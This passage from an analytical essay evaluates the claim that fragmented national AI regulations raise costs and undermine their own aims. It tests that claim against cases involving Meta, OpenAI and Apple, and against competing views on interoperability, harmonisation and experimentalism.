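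Giardini's team has continued to collect texts but doesn't seem to have repeated the count, so it is unclear whether national AI rules have become more or less similar since 2024. An older version of CLaiRK's library, Digital Policy Alert's *Explore Clairk's document collection*, had 12 documents open to everyone and 785 more for registered users, on subjects from trade agreements to privacy. Its AI section included South Korea's Basic Act, Japan's law on AI research and use, and Vietnam's law on the digital technology industry. The current version of the site also lets users compare successive versions of the same law.

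## His argument that uncoordinated rules do harm, and the replies to it

Giardini thinks that differences between national AI rules harm both the companies that follow them and the governments that write them. He and Fritz make this argument most fully in their ProMarket article, where they describe governments as regulating AI "at full speed but in blind flight". Their reasoning about costs is plausible, but most of the company cases they cite have other explanations.

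### How divergence could reduce innovation

Fritz and Giardini found that national rules differ even where governments share goals. They argue that a firm selling in several countries has to learn each set of rules and often change its product to match. Some firms will find this too expensive and leave a market. Consumers there then lose a product, and other businesses lose a tool for developing their own products. Small firms suffer most because they have fewer resources for compliance. Eventually only large firms can afford to operate worldwide and benefit from economies of scale, which weakens competition and slows innovation.

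The authors say they don't think AI regulation in itself stifles innovation. They object to the lack of coordination, so strict but compatible rules should worry them less than mild rules that conflict. They compare this to child safety online, where complicated rules may lead companies to exclude all children instead of working out what each law requires. They argue that AI firms may exclude whole countries for the same reason.

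The claim about small firms makes sense because many compliance costs are fixed. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* (2025) lists three costs of conflicting laws: finding out what each one requires, adapting the product, and losing the network benefits of one worldwide service. The first two don't fall much when a firm has fewer customers, since a lawyer, for example, charges about the same to read a statute for a company with a thousand users as for one with a million.

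The size of the effect is unclear, and Fritz and Giardini give no estimate. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, agree that complex and incoherent rules hit start-ups and smaller companies hardest. They cite a 2023 estimate from APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11 to 44 percent a year. That range is wide, and it describes a possible gain rather than a measured loss.

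### Rules that work against their own aims

Second, Fritz and Giardini claim that divergent rules defeat the purposes of regulation. Their first example is the duty to notify authorities and affected people of an AI incident, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a malfunction that leaks personal data. Governments want early notice so that someone can limit the damage. But they set different deadlines, ask for different information and name different recipients, so a firm may spend the first days after an incident filling in forms instead of fixing the problem.

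The authors acknowledge that this is an old problem in cybersecurity. They point out that Brazil and the EU are adding AI notifications to those that cybersecurity and data protection laws already require, so a firm may have to send several in each market. A government could solve this part of the problem without international coordination by accepting one report and passing it to the other authorities. The authors don't cite an incident in which paperwork delayed the response, and a large company would probably assign the paperwork and the response to different people.

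Their other example is transparency. Many rules require disclosure only in certain contexts, such as deepfakes or high-risk systems, and few users know which ones. People who get used to seeing labels may assume that anything without one comes from a human. The problem is worse for people who follow media from several countries, because when a label appears depends on where the content was made.

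This is a prediction about psychology, and the authors offer no study of users to support it. It also has more to do with gaps in the rules than with differences between them. If every country adopted the same narrow rule on deepfakes, people could still mistake an unlabelled chatbot for a person. Only the confusion of readers who follow international media depends on differences between countries' rules.

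### Meta, OpenAI and Apple

Fritz and Giardini write that evidence of fragmentation "is already emerging" and cite decisions by three American companies.

Meta had planned to train its language models on public posts by adult users in Europe. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked Meta to wait. Fratta (2024) wrote for Meta, in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, that without local data the company could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", so it couldn't launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the moment. A month later Meta said it would also withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act.

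The delay to the assistant lasted about nine months. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced the assistant's launch in 41 European countries in March 2025, beginning with a chat function in six languages. According to McKay's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, Meta had not trained it on EU users' data, so the company could launch without that data after all. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the training dispute ended after the regulator asked its European counterparts for a joint opinion, which they issued in December 2024. Meta then improved its notices to users, its objection form and its data filters, and planned to begin training on 27 May 2025.

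Meta's difficulty in this case came from one law rather than many. The United Kingdom has a nearly identical privacy law, yet Meta planned to release the multimodal models there because it saw less uncertainty. A representative told Axios that European regulators took much longer to interpret existing law. Giardini and Fritz's clause-by-clause method would have shown almost no difference between the two laws, because it compares their texts and not how regulators apply them. The case still offers some support for coordination, since the Irish regulator sought the joint opinion to get a consistent answer across Europe, and Meta revised its plans after receiving it.

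The OpenAI case is weaker. Fritz and Giardini write that the company "fully exited China in 2024", but it had never officially offered its services there. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported that OpenAI was enforcing an existing policy by blocking access to its API, the interface through which developers build its models into their own software. Many Chinese developers had been using virtual private networks to get around the restriction. China had also long blocked ChatGPT, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted. OpenAI gave no specific reason for the change, but the US government was pushing at the time to limit Chinese access to advanced AI. Security policy is a more likely cause than compliance costs, which are small for a product that isn't officially on sale.

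OpenAI also continued to serve Chinese companies outside China. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, reported that OpenAI and Google supplied the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, adds that OpenAI allows this where it can monitor for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing one. A month earlier, OpenAI had cut off users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign units. All three American developers face the same export laws, so much of the difference comes from company policy.

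Apple's removal of generative AI apps from its Chinese App Store in 2023 is the best example, because a rule actually closed a market. Apple told a developer, in a letter quoted by Gizmodo, that ChatGPT lacked the permit China requires. China's regulation on generative AI took effect on 15 August that year, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2023). But this was a single country's licensing requirement, and its purpose is partly political. Giardini explains in his IMD article that providers in China must ensure that AI output adheres to government values. Better coordination with other countries would be unlikely to get ChatGPT a permit.

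Apple announced in June 2024 that Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, would not reach EU users that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give competitors access on equal terms. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* reported that Apple saw this requirement as a risk to its products' integrity. Fortune (2024) reported that Mac users in the EU would still get the features, because the requirement covers the operating systems of iPhones and iPads but not that of Macs. The features came to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025.

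Apple did the same with its new assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026. It again exempted Macs from the delay but gave no date for iPhones and iPads (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*). Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, describes two incompatible accounts. Apple said it had designed a solution and a plan to introduce it over 18 months, which the European Commission rejected. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the law prevented a launch.

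The AI Act applies to Macs as much as to iPhones, so AI rules can't explain why Apple treats them differently. The Digital Markets Act also places its burden on the largest companies to make room for others, whereas Fritz and Giardini fear rules that hurt small firms most. Differences between countries do matter in one respect, because Apple can afford to hold a product back from the EU if it can sell it elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues mention Apple's and Meta's refusals to launch in Europe, alongside lobbying, as a way to push back against regulation. If they are right, the companies' public explanations are weak evidence of what compliance would have cost.

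None of these cases involves a small firm, although small firms are central to the argument. That doesn't disprove the argument, since a start-up that decides not to enter Brazil, for example, is unlikely to announce it. A survey asking smaller AI companies which countries they had avoided and why would be a much better test.

### Interoperability as the remedy

Fritz and Giardini think a single world rulebook is neither realistic nor desirable. They want governments to link different sets of rules instead. Their main example is a document called a crosswalk, which matches the items in Singapore's AI Verify to those in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Both frameworks are voluntary. A company that has used AI Verify to test a recruitment tool for bias, for instance, can look up which parts of the NIST framework that test helps to satisfy and avoid repeating the work.

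This was an easy case because no company has to follow either framework and no regulator has to accept the results, whereas binding rules are harder. A crosswalk between the Chinese and European rules on marking AI-generated content would show where the two overlap to a developer, who would still need a visible label for one and a machine-readable mark for the other. Governments would need mutual recognition to remove a duty, as Fritz and Giardini recommended for data rules in 2023.

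Besides crosswalks, Faveri and colleagues propose several other steps that stop short of uniform rules. Governments' own laws could refer to international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Governments could also test joint arrangements in a few important sectors and write AI provisions into trade agreements.

More recent work on mapping AI governance mostly supports the remedy. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among officials and experts about a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*. The draft sorts policy instruments into layers, from abstract to concrete, and traces how they build on one another. *Decoding AI Governance* argues that the system can stay coherent without converging if its parts are well connected, which is close to Giardini's position. Participants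 proposed mapping national frameworks to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and a G7 code of conduct, to show firms that complying with one largely satisfies the others. They also wanted common definitions of incidents, including a distinction between near misses and failures, which would help with the notification problem.

One participant objected to applying the word "interoperability" to laws, as Fritz and Giardini do. The participant argued that the word properly describes technical systems that exchange information, and that laws should aim for compatibility, where different rules coexist and preserve policy differences. Otherwise, on this view, people may mistake a contested political choice for a technical necessity. Fritz and Giardini's definition already allows for different laws, so the objection concerns their term more than their proposal. But better paperwork can't reconcile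 a ban on social scoring with a rule that permits it, and calling that conflict a lack of interoperability makes it sound like a technical fault.

Participants also warned that harmonisation can push standards towards the weakest rules that every country will accept. Crosswalks avoid this because they leave each standard unchanged, but mutual recognition could let a company get approval in the laxest country and use it everywhere else.

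### Advice to companies

In the IMD article, Giardini takes the differences as given and advises executives on dealing with them. A company that adds AI to products across Asia, he writes, must consider China's data regime, India's consumer protection framework and Australia's online safety rules. Engineers must then adapt the product to each market. He also noted that the fate of the American executive order depended on the 2024 election, which shows that a change of policy in one country can make a company's plans fail.

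To show that breaking the rules is costly, Giardini cites California's suspension of the driverless-car permit held by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. He dates this to 2024, but it happened in October 2023. The case shows how much a company can lose when its business depends on one permit, but it is a poor example of divergence because a single American state made the decision in Cruise's home market. Cruise was also not typical of his readers, who mostly buy AI and build it into other products. He acknowledges that enforcement at the time targeted those who build models.

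The advice is awkward for his wider argument, because if executives treat compliance as a cost of expansion, some will sensibly stay out of certain countries and the market will become more fragmented. Only governments can change this, which may be why he makes the case for coordination to a policy audience.

### The case for living with different rules

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has published a direct challenge to hopes of coordination, titled *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*. The piece describes 2025 as the year when regulatory fragmentation replaced the ideal of consistent rules across countries. It predicts that the decisions that matter will come from places where people use AI, such as banks, pharmaceutical laboratories and city governments, and argues that companies that learn to navigate different rules will shape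 the technology's future.

Fritz and Giardini already accept that some divergence is inevitable, because countries have competing interests and different values. Giardini's advice to executives is much like CFR's. But they still have a good reply. Companies with large legal departments are best able to navigate dozens of legal systems, and accepting fragmentation doesn't reduce the cost for anyone else.

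Lancieri and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty, because they don't think the differences are an accident. They model regulation as a game in which governments write rules, companies comply, evade or leave, and governments respond. Different local rules can coexist well if products are cheap to adapt. With consumer protection, for example, companies change a warranty or a disclosure and sell much the same product. Where economies of scale matter more, countries may harmonise their rules, or companies may adopt the strictest rule everywhere, as Apple did when it put the EU's USB-C charging port on iPhones worldwide. The fourth outcome is fragmentation, in which each country insists on its own rules regardless of how much scale is lost.

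They predict that AI rules will fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation. Governments see leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and some may accept worse models in return for an advantage over competitors. They expect cooperation mostly within blocs. The United States and Europe might align some rules, partly to make isolation more damaging for China. Broad harmonisation would need something like a worldwide consensus that AI threatens humanity. The international call in September 2026 for control of frontier AI models is a step in that direction, but agreeing on a common law would be far harder.

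If this is right, more information about other countries' rules will help only where governments differ by accident. Fritz and Giardini call the consequences of fragmentation "unintended, but predictable", which fits duplicate incident forms much better than China's permits or America's pressure over access to its models. Their paper on data rules separated policies that split markets on purpose from those that do so by mistake. Applying that distinction to the requirements in their AI study would show how much their remedy could achieve. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe were optimistic and saw divergence as mostly a matter of language and infrastructure, not goals.

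Crum (2025) makes the most positive case for variety in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, drawing on a theory called experimentalist governance. When nobody knows which rules work, jurisdictions can try different ones, watch the results and copy what succeeds. Early harmonisation could entrench a mistake everywhere. Crum finds this approach even within the AI Act, which leaves supervision of high-risk systems largely to national authorities but centralises that of general-purpose models, so that one method may eventually prove better. Crum also thinks companies can adapt AI products to each market fairly easily, especially when the AI is part of a car or a medical device, which would make divergence less costly than Fritz and Giardini fear.

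The point about cost is stronger for applications than for the large models they run on. Lancieri and colleagues stress that such models need great scale to be efficient, and a rule on training data could force a developer to train a separate version for one region. Complying with a rule on how a chatbot introduces itself takes only a small change.

There is little disagreement that governments should learn from one another's rules. Fritz and Giardini tell governments drafting information rights to learn from the Brazilian, South Korean and EU texts. But experiments with different rules are useful only if someone measures the results, and comparing legal texts can't do that. A government choosing between a visible label and a machine-readable watermark can use CLaiRK to see how others have worded the duty, but it would need tests with real users to learn which one leaves fewer people deceived.
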